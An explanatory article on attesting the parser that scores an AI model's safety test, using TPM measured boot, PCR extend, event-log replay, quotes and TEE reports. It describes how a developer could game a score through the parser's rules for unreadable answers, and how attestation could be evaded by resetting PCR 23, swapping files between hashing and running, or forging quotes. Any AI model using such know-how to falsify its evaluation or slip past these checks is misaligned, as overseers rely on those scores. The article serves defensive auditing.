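# Attesting the software that judges an AI system's outputs: platform configuration registers and measured boot

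## Why an auditor asks which software judged the output

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which software it has started. The computer takes a short fingerprint of each program before running it, stores the fingerprints where ordinary software cannot overwrite them, and signs them with a key that never leaves the hardware. Network operators, for example, want this proof before they admit a device. It could also help people who rely on judgements about AI systems, because a program usually produces those judgements, and a slightly different program may produce different ones.

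### A score and the program behind it

Suppose a developer wants to release a language model. A regulator will allow the release if the model scores at least 75% on a safety test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and an auditor has to confirm the score. The developer runs the test on its own server. The model answers in free text, so a small program, the parser, searches each response for a letter from A to D and compares it with the answer key. If the parser finds no letter, it counts the response as wrong. If it finds the right letter in 700 responses, a wrong letter in 200 and no letter in the other 100, the model scores 70% and fails.

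The developer can turn this into a pass without touching the model. It only has to change what the parser does with the 100 unreadable responses:

| Rule for unreadable responses | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 700 / 1,000 | 70.0% |
| Pick one of the four letters at random | about 725 / 1,000 | about 72.5% |
| Leave them out | 700 / 900 | 77.8% |
| Count them as right | 800 / 1,000 | 80.0% |

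The last rule is easier to defend than it looks, since a developer could argue that a model that declines to pick any option has behaved safely. Changes of this kind can move the score by no more than the share of unreadable responses, which is ten points here. A developer who also alters the search for the letter can exceed that limit. If the search pattern misses wrong answers more often than right ones, it disproportionately marks wrong answers as unreadable, and a parser that leaves out unreadable responses then drops them from the score.

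The numbers above are invented, but real scoring programs can differ by more. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had the open-weight model Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 grade-school maths problems once, then scored the same saved responses under three extraction rules. The score was 90.37% when the rule took the last number in each response and 87.87% when it took the number after a prescribed marker. A looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it picked up intermediate arithmetic in some responses.

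Pattern matching can cause large scoring errors even on multiple-choice questions, which give a program fewer chances to mistake something else for the answer than a maths solution full of numbers does. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) traced a 29.5-point difference in scores on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, to a single character in the matching pattern. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) scored 36 models by pattern matching and compared the results with labels from another language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tasks, pattern matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places. Unreadable responses account for only half a point of that loss. Nearly all of it arose when the program compared the extracted text with the answer key.

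The rule for unreadable answers matters more when there are more of them. In one cybersecurity task that *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined, accuracy was 100.0% as a share of readable answers and 0.2% as a share of all answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) also leaves unreadable answers out, but this hardly affects its overall result because only 71 of 102,048 responses went unscored. The stricter rule in the developer's original parser is ordinary. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by default scores a missing answer as 0.0 when it averages repeated attempts, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. Its maths scorer also marks output with no readable answer as incorrect, according to UK AISI's documentation.

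Parser errors can also favour one model over another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a scorer that took the last option letter mentioned anywhere in a response. Models lost marks when they stated an answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one test, this gave the paper's own fine-tuned model a false gain of 29.8 points, which the researchers believed and wrote up before withdrawing it. The leaderboard of *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, had a lenient fallback for models that ignored the answer format. As a result, a model that followed the format on 6% of examination items ranked two places above one that followed it on 95%. The project now publishes the share of readable answers next to each accuracy figure.

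These were accidents and defensible choices, so they are not evidence of how often developers rig a parser on purpose, but they do show how much a developer could gain by doing so. Researchers could measure the errors because they had the raw responses. An auditor who has authentic responses and the answer key does not need attestation, because they can run the approved parser again. But sometimes the developer cannot hand over the responses, perhaps because they contain hazardous material or would reveal secret questions. Rerunning the parser is also not enough when it decides in real time whether to permit an AI system's action, because a later check cannot stop the action. In such cases the auditor has only the developer's word for which program ran.

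### What "trusted parser" means

Here, a trusted parser is the small program that reads an AI system's raw output and turns it into a verdict that others rely on, such as a score, a pass or fail, or a permitted action. The phrase has no standard definition in AI governance, but work on verified checkers (programs with a mathematical proof that they accept only valid results) uses it for the component that reads the input and that users must trust. For example, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) claims a certified property only "for the input as read by the trusted parser". *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) lists the parser and decoder first among nine trusted components. The parser in the safety test does more than either of these because it also issues the verdict.

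"Trusted" means relied upon, not proven correct. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues make the same distinction in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, where trust is a choice one party makes about a system and trustworthiness is a quality of the system that can inform that choice. The regulator who acts on the 70% trusts the parser, whether or not anyone has looked at its code.

### The tools an attestation needs

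A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always yields the same hash, a small change yields a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build two files with the same hash under a sound modern function. If the auditor keeps the hash of an approved parser, even a one-character edit to the parser's matching pattern will produce a mismatch. A measurement is the hash of a piece of software or configuration, taken before the machine uses it. The reference value is the measurement that the approved version should produce.

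A hash doesn't show who computed it, so the developer could run the altered parser and send the auditor the hash of the approved one. A digital signature does show who signed a message. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. But a signature made with the developer's own key would not help much. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) makes this point about signed logs of AI agents' actions. Such a signature proves that a key in the software's possession produced the record, but not what the software was. In a self-report, Sokolov writes, "the witness is also the suspect". The signing key therefore has to be kept where the developer's software cannot reach it.

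The measurements are often stored in a trusted platform module (TPM). A TPM is a chip, or firmware or a virtual device with the same interface, that holds registers ordinary software cannot overwrite and keys it cannot read. The measurements go into its platform configuration registers (PCRs). Apart from defined resets, software can change a PCR only by combining a new measurement with the old value, so the final value depends on every measurement and on their order. On request, the TPM signs the register values with an attestation key, and the signed statement is called a quote.

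The auditor still has to know that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM and not to a program imitating one. The auditor can check this using certificates, which are signed statements that a certain key belongs to a certain holder. The chip's manufacturer might certify the chip's key, and a higher authority might certify the manufacturer's key, and so on up to a root key that the auditor already accepts. The developer could also save a quote from a day when the approved parser was running and send it again later. To prevent this, the auditor sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the TPM includes it in what it signs, so an old quote will not contain the new number.

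Some systems use a trusted execution environment (TEE) instead of a TPM or alongside one. A TEE is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, so even the operating system outside it cannot read or change the code and data inside. It may hold one program (an enclave) or a whole virtual machine (a confidential virtual machine). Far less other software could interfere with a parser in an enclave.

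The last term, the trusted computing base, concerns how much of the surrounding software can interfere. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, credits Rushby in 1981 with the idea that the security of a whole system can depend on a subset of its components, if those components behave as expected. For the safety test on an ordinary server, this subset includes the processor, the TPM, the firmware, the operating system and the parser. A fault in any of them could falsify the score or the report about it.

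The measurements come from a measured boot, a start-up in which each stage measures the next before handing over control. Measured boot records what ran without blocking anything, while secure boot blocks software that lacks an accepted signature and need not keep a record. The auditor needs the record because a developer who held an accepted signing key could run altered software under secure boot without the auditor finding out.

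### Who reports, who checks and who decides

The standard names for the parties come from Birkholz and colleagues' architecture, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) announced in January 2023 as RFC 9334. The document has the IETF's consensus behind it, but it is informational and does not have the status of an internet standard. It distinguishes three main roles:

- The attester produces evidence about its own state. In the safety test this is the developer's server, on which the parser runs.
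- The verifier appraises that evidence and issues a result. This is the auditor.
- The relying party uses the result to decide something. This is the regulator, who permits or refuses the release.

Attestation also depends on an endorser and a reference value provider. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign. The reference value provider supplies the measurements that the verifier should expect. For a safety test, the organisation that wrote the test is a better candidate for this second role than the manufacturer that Birkholz and colleagues expect to fill it, because a chip maker cannot know what the test's parser should look like. If the developer supplied the reference value and nobody reviewed the parser behind it, the auditor would learn only that the developer had run the program it said it would run.

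The architecture allows one entity to hold several roles and evidence to take different routes. In the passport model, the developer's server sends its evidence to the auditor, receives a result and presents it to the regulator. In the background-check model, the server gives the evidence to the regulator, which forwards it to the auditor for a result. In both models the regulator has to trust the auditor, and it may first request an attestation from the auditor's own checking machine.

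The closest example in RFC 9334, which does not discuss test scores, is a manufacturer who releases a machine-learning model only to devices that have passed attestation, to keep the model secret. Sokolov applies the RFC's roles to records of AI agents' actions and stresses the separation between verifier and relying party. He writes that in a self-report these two are the same software, whereas the architecture keeps the verifier separate from both the attester and the relying party.

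### Where the hardware came from, and the objection to it

The technology began in the personal-computer industry. In October 1999 companies including Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance. It released version 1.0 of its specifications in January 2001, and IBM built features based on them into a ThinkPad laptop in 2002. The Trusted Computing Group succeeded the alliance in 2003, and its TPM 1.2 specification became an international standard in 2009. The group announced TPM 2.0, which is not backward compatible, in April 2014. TPM 2.0 became an international standard in 2015, and Windows 11 requires it. The group has kept revising the specification.

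Opposition came mainly from the free-software movement. Its members objected that the hardware protects a computer against its owner as well as on the owner's behalf, and Richard Stallman, the movement's best-known campaigner, called the approach "treacherous computing". Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned that whoever controlled the infrastructure would gain enormous power. For example, a software company could encrypt documents so that only its own products opened them, or delete a document from other people's machines after a court ruled against the document. Some critics proposed "owner override", which would let a physically present owner make the machine report whatever software the owner chose.

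Members of the Trusted Computing Group refused to build owner override. Supporters of trusted computing replied that an owner with this power could forge any report, so nobody at a distance would have a reason to believe one. This reply is persuasive for the safety test, because the server's owner is the developer being examined, who could run the altered parser and report the approved one. It does less to answer Anderson, whose complaint was about who holds the power. Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation still requires trust, since the auditor must rely on the chip manufacturer's word instead of the developer's.

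## How a measured boot records the parser in a register

Before the developer's server can run the parser, it runs firmware, a boot loader and an operating system, and any of these could change what the parser does. A measured boot records them in the TPM's platform configuration registers, each of which holds a single hash. Three Trusted Computing Group specifications set the rules for PCs, and servers built from PC technology generally follow them. The *TPM 2.0 Library*, now at version 185 (March 2026), defines everything a TPM can do. The *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft of version 1.07, sets out which of those functions a PC's TPM must provide. The *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) sets out what the firmware must measure and into which register. The group still lists version 1.06 of this specification as the latest.

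### The extend operation

When software sends a measurement to a PCR, the TPM computes the register's new value like this:

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

Here, in what is called the extend operation, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins the two values end to end. With SHA-256, the old value and the measurement are 32 bytes each, and the TPM replaces the old value with the 32-byte hash of all 64 bytes. The register stays the same size however many measurements go into it, so a chip with very little memory can record a long start-up.

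A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a register holds a whole number from 0 to 100, starts at 0 and follows this rule:

`new = (7 × old + measurement) mod 101`

The last part means that the TPM keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The server starts four programs:

| Program | Measurement | 7 × old + measurement | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
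| Boot loader | 30 | 84 + 30 = 114 | 13 |
| Kernel | 45 | 91 + 45 = 136 | 35 |
| Parser | 8 | 245 + 8 = 253 | 51 |

An auditor who knows the four approved measurements expects the register to end at 51. If the developer alters the parser so that its measurement becomes 9, the register ends at 52.

The register's final value also depends on the order of the measurements. If the kernel came before the boot loader, the register would go through 12, 28 and 24 and end at 75, even though the four measurements are the same. A register that added them up would show 95 either way. The real operation also depends on order, which helps the auditor because a program can interfere with whatever starts after it.

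Suppose the developer has run the altered parser and wants to change the register from 52 back to 51. The TPM has no command for removing a measurement, so the developer can only add more. In the toy example, adding one is enough. Extending the register with 91 gives 7 × 52 + 91 = 455, which leaves a remainder of 51, the same value as if the approved parser had run. The TPM accepts 91 because it never checks whether a measurement is the hash of a real program.

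SHA-256 prevents this forgery. Nobody knows a practical way to choose a measurement that produces a particular result, so the developer would need about 2^256 guesses, or roughly 10^77. At a billion billion guesses a second, that would take about 10^59 seconds. The Trusted Computing Group's draft requires TPMs to support SHA-256 and the longer SHA-384. It bars SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have built two different files with the same hash.

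A TPM may keep several sets of registers, called banks, each using a different hash function. Firmware has to extend its measurements into every active bank. Otherwise, later software could fill an untouched bank with approved measurements and present that bank to the auditor.

### From the first code to the file system

A register contains only what some program has sent to the TPM, so the record depends on the program that does the measuring. Each program measures the next, starting with code that the Trusted Computing Group calls the static root of trust for measurement. Only the manufacturer must be able to change this code, and the processor must start there after every reset.

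Each program is measured before it runs, so an altered program can falsify the measurements of programs that start after it but cannot keep its own out of the register. Suppose the developer alters the boot loader so that it starts the altered parser but reports the approved one. The firmware measures the altered loader, say as 31, before the loader can do anything, and the toy register moves to 14 instead of 13. The loader then sends the kernel's 45 and a false 8 for the parser. The register ends at 100, so the auditor notices the change.

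For the same reason, the Trusted Computing Group warns verifiers not to ignore code from a failed boot attempt. Malicious code could run, take control and then record events that make it look as if it never ran.

The auditor has no comparable protection against the first code that runs. That code may report its own measurement, so a flaw in it could falsify the whole record. Some hardware measures this code before running it, but the auditor must then trust the hardware instead.

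The specification also closes off several ways of starting the record again:

- The TPM and the processor must reset together. If the developer could reset only the TPM, the altered software would keep running while the registers returned to their starting values, and it could then extend 12, 30, 45 and 8.
- If the first code cannot initialise the TPM, it normally has to make the TPM inaccessible, restart the machine or disable it. Otherwise later software might initialise the TPM and record false measurements.
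- If the firmware fails to measure part of itself, it must extend an error value into PCRs 0 to 7, after which they can no longer match the approved values.
- An owner may be allowed to switch measurement off, but the firmware then has to disable the TPM as well.

On a typical PC, the first code to run measures the rest of the manufacturer's firmware, which then measures drivers stored on add-in cards, followed by the boot loader. Because a TPM is usually a slow chip on a slow connection, the main processor does most of the hashing and sends the TPM only the resulting hash. Before handing over to the boot loader, the firmware extends a fixed separator value into PCRs 0 to 7. The separator marks where the firmware's control ended, so a later measurement by the loader cannot pass for one of the firmware's.

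The boot loader should then measure the kernel, the core of the operating system. The firmware specification does not govern boot loaders or operating systems, so it contains only a warning that a loader that does not measure what it starts will break the chain. On Linux, systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most distributions, provides a small program that takes these measurements. The program works with a unified kernel image, a single file that holds the kernel, its settings and a small temporary file system for early start-up, and it measures each part separately. The kernel then opens the main file system, which contains the parser.

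### What the registers hold, and how an auditor replays the log

The firmware specification assigns PCRs 0 to 7 to the firmware and leaves PCRs 8 to 15 to the operating system. On a PC that runs Linux with systemd, the main ones hold the following:

| PCR | What it records |
|---|---|
| 0 | The manufacturer's firmware |
| 1 | Firmware settings, including the order in which the machine tries its disks |
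| 2 and 3 | Drivers from add-in cards, and their settings |
| 4 | The boot loader and the attempts to boot |
| 5 | The boot loader's settings and the disk's partition table |
| 7 | The secure boot policy, which covers the signatures the machine accepts |
| 8 and 9 | On machines that use the GRUB boot loader, its commands and the files it reads |
| 10 | Files that the kernel measures while the system runs, if the owner switches this on |
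| 11 | The parts of the unified kernel image, and the phases of the start-up |
| 12 | Kernel settings supplied separately from the image |
| 13 | Extensions to the operating system |
| 15 | The identity of the machine and its file systems |

Other firmware may use the registers differently. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* shows that coreboot, an open-source alternative to manufacturers' firmware, puts the first measuring code in PCR 2 and uses PCR 0 for flags about developer and recovery mode. An auditor therefore can't compare PCR 0 across machines without knowing which firmware they run. Firmware also doesn't always follow the specification. Systemd's developers found that many machines fail to measure a table of hardware information that can carry settings for the operating system, so systemd measures parts of that table itself.

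A final value such as 51 shows whether everything matched, but if something did not match, the value gives no hint of what it was. The software that takes the measurements therefore also writes an event log, which lists each measurement with its register and a description. To use the log, the auditor replays it:

1. Take the register's starting value, which is usually zero.
2. Extend the logged measurements for that register in order, using the same formula as the TPM.
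3. Compare the result with the register value that the TPM has signed.
4. If they agree, compare each logged measurement with its reference value.

If the developer runs the altered parser and then edits the log to list 12, 30, 45 and 8, the replay gives 51. The signed register value is 52, so the auditor rejects the log. The log can therefore stay in ordinary memory, even though the developer can edit it there. An unedited log lists 9 last, so the replay gives 52, which matches the register, and the auditor can see that only the parser changed.

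The register protects the measurements in the log, but often not the descriptions next to them. A developer could label the altered parser's hash "approved parser" and the replay would still match the register, so the auditor has to rely on the hash. Some entries are only informational, and a replay has to leave them out of the calculation because the firmware never extends them into a register. The replay may still need to read one of them to find the starting value of PCR 0, which ends in 4 instead of being zero if the hardware measured the first code.

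When firmware hashes a boot loader's file, it leaves out some parts, such as the signature, as the rules for this file format require. An auditor who computes the reference value by running an ordinary hashing tool on the whole file will get a different number.

The log may also be in several pieces. The firmware's log stops around the point where the operating system takes over, and systemd logs later measurements separately. PCR 11 receives measurements from both periods, so the auditor has to replay the two logs in order. The documentation for Dasharo, a firmware project based on coreboot, notes that failing to reconstruct some registers does not necessarily mean the firmware is faulty, since boot loaders add their own measurements. Some registers also change between start-ups for harmless reasons, which makes them hard to predict.

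### Ways to include the parser

An ordinary measured boot stops before it reaches applications. When systemd records the main file system in PCR 15, it measures a text string with the file system's type, label and identifiers, but not the files. The developer could replace the parser without changing any register in the table, unless the owner had switched on the file measurements in PCR 10. In the toy, the record ends at 35 after the kernel, whichever parser runs. The parser's hash gets into the record only if somebody adds a step, and there are four main ways to do this.

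**A read-only disk image.** The developer puts the parser and everything it needs to run into one disk image. Software divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each block. It then packs the hashes into new blocks and hashes those, repeating until one hash is left, the root hash. Each block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes. An image of one gibibyte has 262,144 blocks, so the next levels have 2,048 blocks, 16 blocks and one block, and the root hash is the hash of that last block. The Linux kernel feature dm-verity checks each block against this tree when a program reads it, and does not return a block that fails the check. Measuring the 32-byte root hash is therefore enough to cover every byte in the image.

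The kernel settings, which the boot already measures, can include the root hash. On machines that boot through systemd's own start-up program, systemd also measures the root hash of each such image before activating it. Because the TPM has few standard registers, systemd uses an additional one for this, which is an area of the TPM's storage that software can only extend. But anyone with access to the TPM can delete an additional register and create it again with a fresh value. To make this visible, systemd records the identity of each additional register in PCR 9 and permits the first write only early in the start-up.

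A measured image does not guarantee that the parser inside it produced the score. An administrator might leave the image unchanged and start a different parser from another disk. To rule this out, the image should hold the whole operating system, set up so that nobody can log in and run other code.

The **Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)** is part of the Linux kernel. Before a program can run or read a file covered by the policy, IMA hashes the file, adds an entry to its own log and extends PCR 10. It works on an ordinary server with a writable disk, and it also records other software that could interfere with the parser.

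The policy decides which files IMA covers, and it can easily miss a parser. IMA's standard policy covers programs, shared libraries and files that the administrator account reads. Suppose the parser is a Python script that an ordinary user runs by passing it to the Python interpreter. IMA records the interpreter because the kernel runs it as a program. The interpreter then opens the script as a data file, which the standard policy ignores because an ordinary user is reading it. The developer could therefore change the matching pattern without affecting PCR 10. The auditor has to insist on a policy that covers the script and check that the server used that policy.

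Even with a good policy, the auditor gets a log that may have thousands of entries, in an order that varies between start-ups. PCR 10 therefore has no single approved value. The auditor has to replay the log and decide whether to trust each file in it, since any unfamiliar program with enough privileges could have changed what the parser did.

A small loader hashes the parser, extends the hash into a register and then starts the parser. systemd includes a tool for extending registers from a running system and uses it to record the phases of start-up. This method is the simplest to build, and the loader can record settings files in the same way.

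However, the TPM accepts measurements for PCRs 0 to 15 from any software that has access to it. A program could send the approved parser's hash and then run another parser, or none. The auditor therefore has to know that the loader is part of the measured chain, that it behaves correctly, and that nothing else on the server can start a parser. The loader must also hash the copy it runs. If it hashes the file on disk and then reopens it to run it, the developer can swap the file in between.

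When the parser runs in an Intel SGX enclave, the processor hashes the enclave's contents as software loads them into protected memory, and it fixes the result before the enclave can start. The processor keeps this hash itself, so the enclave needs no PCR. The operating system loads the contents, but if it loads something different, the hash changes. The auditor can therefore check the parser and its libraries by comparing one hash, without reference values for the boot loader or the kernel.

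The processor hashes a confidential virtual machine's initial memory, which may contain little more than virtual firmware. In that case, the kernel and the parser need a measured boot inside the virtual machine. Intel's confidential virtual machines provide four registers for this, which work much like PCRs.

For the safety test, the read-only image seems best if the developer can dedicate a server to scoring, because the auditor can approve the whole system once and then expect the same root hash every time. If the server has to run other software that the auditor cannot approve, an enclave is better. IMA is better suited to an organisation checking what ran on its own servers than to an outsider who must judge every log entry.

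### Registers that software can reset

A developer who chooses the explicit extend also has to choose a register. PCR 23 is a bad choice because ordinary software can reset it, even though the specification reserves it for applications.

Suppose PCR 23 starts at zero in the toy and the loader records the altered parser, so the register holds 9. The developer resets the register to zero and extends 8. It now holds 8, as if the approved parser had run. PCR 16, which is for debugging, has the same weakness. The TPM also keeps a counter of changes to its registers, but according to the Trusted Computing Group's draft, changes to PCRs 16 and 23 do not advance it, so the counter would not reveal the reset.

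The reset rules depend on what the specification calls locality. A TPM has five localities, numbered 0 to 4, which tell it what kind of component sent a command. Firmware, the operating system and applications normally use locality 0, and more privileged software uses localities 1 to 3. Locality 4 is for the hardware or for the first measuring code. The draft sets these rules:

| PCR | Can a reset command clear it? | Does a dynamic launch clear it? |
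|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | No | No |
| 16 and 23 | Yes, from localities 0 to 3 | No |
| 17 to 19 | No | Yes |
| 20 to 22 | Yes, from localities 2 and 3 | Yes |

Only a restart clears PCRs 0 to 15, so a loader should put the parser's hash in one of the registers from 8 to 15. If the loader measures the parser each time it starts, the toy register holds 51 after the first run and 62 after the second, although nothing has changed. The auditor then has to replay the log instead of comparing the register with one fixed value. Developers may want to avoid this by using a resettable register, but its contents could then be cleared without a restart.

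The TPM relies on the hardware that controls the connection to keep ordinary software out of the higher localities. The TPM itself acts on a command at whatever locality the command arrives.

### Measuring a small program after boot

A measured boot covers a lot of software that has little to do with the parser, and the auditor needs a reference value for all of it. A dynamic launch avoids this by starting a new record on a machine that is already running. In outline, it works like this:

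1. The operating system loads a small program into memory and executes a special processor instruction.
2. The processor stops its other cores from running, turns off interruptions and prevents devices from writing to the program's memory.
3. The hardware uses locality 4 to clear PCRs 17 to 22 and to record the first code of the new chain in PCR 17. On AMD processors this is the start of the program itself. On Intel processors it is a module signed by Intel, which then measures the program.
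4. The processor hands control to the program.

Before a dynamic launch, every bit in PCRs 17 to 22 is a one, and the launch sets them all to zero. No command can set PCRs 17 to 19 to zero, so if the auditor can reproduce the value of PCR 17 by starting from zero, a dynamic launch must have occurred. The ordinary operating system runs at locality 0, where software cannot extend these registers, so it cannot add an approved hash to them.

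The Trusted Computing Group says the new chain does not depend on the start-up chain, except that both rely on the same TPM, although a particular machine may link them. The auditor may then be able to accept the parser's measurement without approving the operating system that loaded it. In the toy example, a dynamic launch of the parser alone would give 8. A real value is harder to predict because PCR 17 includes more than the program's measurement. On Intel servers, it also includes information about the signed module, the processor's own measuring code and the launch policy.

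The drawback is that the small program cannot safely rely on the operating system it has just displaced, so it needs its own code for reading files and using devices. This is realistic for a parser that searches text for a letter from A to D. A parser that needs Python and a dozen libraries would have to include a small operating system. The specification allows this, but the auditor would once again have more software to approve.

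### Settings, prompts and model weights

An approved parser can still return the wrong score if its settings are wrong. In the safety test, the rule for unreadable responses can decide whether the model passes. If the parser reads this rule from a settings file, the developer can turn a fail into a pass without changing the parser's hash. The same applies to a matching pattern or an answer key in a separate file, and to options the developer types when starting the parser. All of these have to be inside the measured image, or the loader has to measure them before the parser reads them.

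Measured boot already treats the machine's own settings this way. For several kinds of code, the firmware specification assigns the code to one register and its settings to another, and systemd separately measures kernel settings that come from outside the kernel image. But these specifications have no equivalent rule for parsers, so the auditor and the developer have to agree on a list of files for each test.

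If the parser uses a language model to judge the responses, the verdict also depends on the prompt, the rubric (the marking instructions) and the model's weights, and on settings such as how random its word choice is. The operating system treats all of these as data, so IMA's standard policy would not measure them when an ordinary user runs the parser. An enclave's hash would not cover files that the enclave reads after it starts.

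Weights can be measured like any other file. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so hashing it at one gigabyte a second would add only 16 seconds to the start-up. A read-only image avoids this wait because the kernel checks each block when the parser loads it. If the parser sends the responses to a model on another company's servers, the developer's TPM can record at most the model's address and name. The auditor would need a separate attestation from the machine that runs the model.

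Some settings should stay secret, and hashing does not always hide them. The Trusted Computing Group tells firmware makers to leave passwords out of certain measurements because the passwords could end up unencrypted in the event log. Logging only a hash is safe for an answer key with 1,000 letters, since there are far too many possible keys to try. A hash does not hide a setting with two possible values, because anyone who reads the log can hash both and see which matches.

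A measurement can also go out of date. The Trusted Computing Group notes that firmware on add-in cards may change while the operating system is running, and PCRs 2 and 3 then hold measurements of the old version until the next boot. A parser that rereads its settings file between runs creates the same problem unless it measures the new settings before using them.

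## How a report is built, tied to one output and checked

After the server measures the parser, the toy register holds 51 for the approved parser or 52 for the altered one. The auditor is remote and sees only the quote that the developer's server passes on. The developer can withhold the quote, but any edit would invalidate its signature.

### The fields of a TPM quote

*TPM2 Quote*, a reference page for developers, lists the fields of the structure that the TPM signs:

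| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `magic` | A fixed four-byte marker, which means that the TPM generated the structure itself |
| `type` | The kind of statement, here a quote |
| `signer` | The name of the attestation key |
| `extraData` | Data from whoever requested the quote, such as the verifier's nonce |
| `clockInfo` | The TPM's clock, two counters of resets and restarts, and a flag for whether the clock is reliable |
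| `firmwareVersion` | The version of the TPM's own firmware |
| `pcrSelect` | The registers that the quote covers, and their bank |
| `pcrDigest` | One hash over the values of those registers |

The signature comes with this structure and covers every field.

The marker stops the developer from writing a false quote and having the TPM sign it. An attestation key is normally restricted, so the TPM uses it to sign only statements it generated or outside data it hashed itself. *Restrict signatures* explains that this outside data may not begin with the marker, so a false quote would have to begin with some other number. This helps only if the auditor's software checks the marker. One open-source TPM library had a quote-checking function that accepted any number in the marker's place, according to Mondoo's *CVE 2024 29040*, a record of the flaw. A compromised machine could therefore have passed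 as a healthy one. The library's developers fixed this in version 4.1.0.

The auditor's nonce goes into `extraData`, which the TPM copies into the quote without interpreting it.

The counters help during long tests. Suppose the safety test runs for six hours and the auditor requests a quote at the start and another at the end. If the reset counter is the same in both, the server did not reboot in between, so the developer could not have cleared the registers, run the altered parser and then booted the approved system again.

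Some TPMs disguise these numbers to protect the owner's privacy. In *Attest spt*, part of the source code of a TPM implementation, the TPM can add secret offsets to both counters and the firmware version. It calculates the offsets from a stored secret and the signing key's name, so they should be the same in every quote signed with that key. The auditor can still compare those quotes, but cannot tell from them whether the TPM's firmware is an old version with a known flaw.

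Whoever requests the quote chooses which registers it covers. A server could leave out the register that holds the parser's measurement and return a genuine quote over the others, so the auditor has to check `pcrSelect` before anything else about the registers. The quote contains a digest of the register values, not the values themselves. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains that the TPM joins the selected values in numerical order and hashes the result. Nobody can recover the individual values from that digest, so the server has to send the event log alongside the quote.

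### How the manufacturer vouches for the attestation key

The auditor's evidence that a real TPM holds the attestation key starts with a different key, the endorsement key. Manufacturers give one to each TPM and issue a certificate for it. The endorsement key can usually only decrypt, so it cannot sign quotes. The TPM creates a separate attestation key for signing, and a certificate authority links the two keys through a challenge. *EK Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version*, a Trusted Computing Group document, gives the usual steps:

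1. The server sends the authority the public half of the attestation key and the certificate for the endorsement key.
2. The authority sends back a challenge. It picks a secret and encrypts it so that only the TPM with that endorsement key can recover it.
3. The server's TPM decrypts the challenge, and the server returns the secret.
4. The authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

The challenge also contains the attestation key's name, which is a hash of its public description. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds a key with that name. If the developer generates a signing key in ordinary software and submits it with a real TPM's certificate, the TPM can decrypt the challenge but will not release the secret. The public description also records whether the key is restricted, so the authority can refuse an unrestricted key, which would sign anything the developer wrote.

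With a virtual TPM, the cloud provider usually takes the manufacturer's place. Google's certificate authority certifies the attestation key of each virtual TPM on its confidential virtual machines. Google's hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, manages the virtual TPM. An auditor who accepts this certificate therefore relies on Google for both the registers and the key.

### Reports from other hardware

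Trusted execution environments produce similar reports under different names:

| Report | Where the component hashes are | Where the caller's data goes | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | In the PCRs, with one digest over the selected PCRs in the quote | `extraData` | The TPM, using an attestation key that the manufacturer or cloud provider certifies directly or indirectly |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves document | PCR0 (the image), PCR1 (kernel and start-up files), PCR2 (the application), and others for identity and signing | `user_data`, with a separate field for a nonce | The Nitro Security Module, under AWS's root certificate |
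| Intel TDX report | MRTD (the virtual machine's initial firmware) and RTMR0 to RTMR3 (whatever starts later) | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | Intel's Quoting Enclave, using an attestation key that a processor-specific key certifies |
| AMD SEV-SNP report | MEASUREMENT, one hash of the virtual machine's initial contents | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes | The AMD Secure Processor, using a chip-specific key that AMD certifies |

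The AMD report has no registers for later stages, so MEASUREMENT may cover little more than the virtual machine's firmware. On Google Cloud, measurements of the later stages go into the virtual TPM, so an auditor who wants to see the parser's hash has to rely on Google again. Intel's RTMR registers avoid this reliance because the processor's TDX module holds them.

How the developer built the virtual machine determines which Intel register holds the parser's measurement. Tsyrulnikov (2026) proposes a format for signed records of AI inferences in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, and states that container platforms and language runtimes commonly extend RTMR2, while the application extends RTMR3. An auditor who checked only MRTD, RTMR0 and RTMR1 could approve the platform without learning which parser was on it.

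The register names are also easy to misread because their meanings vary by platform. PCR0 holds a measurement of the manufacturer's firmware on a PC, but of the enclave image in a Nitro enclave. In NitroTPM, a separate AWS product for ordinary virtual machines, PCR0 and PCR1 always hold constant values. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, this lets AWS update its early boot code without changing the registers. A match on either value therefore doesn't show which version of that code ran.

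### Tying a report to one verdict

Suppose the auditor receives a genuine quote with the register at 51. The server measured the approved parser, but the quote contains no score. The parser may have returned 70.0%, and the developer may write 77.8% in the accompanying letter. Boot measurements identify software, and the same software gives different verdicts on different responses.

To connect the quote with one verdict, the parser calculates a single hash over everything that should go together:

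`d = H(nonce || input hash || output hash || verdict)`

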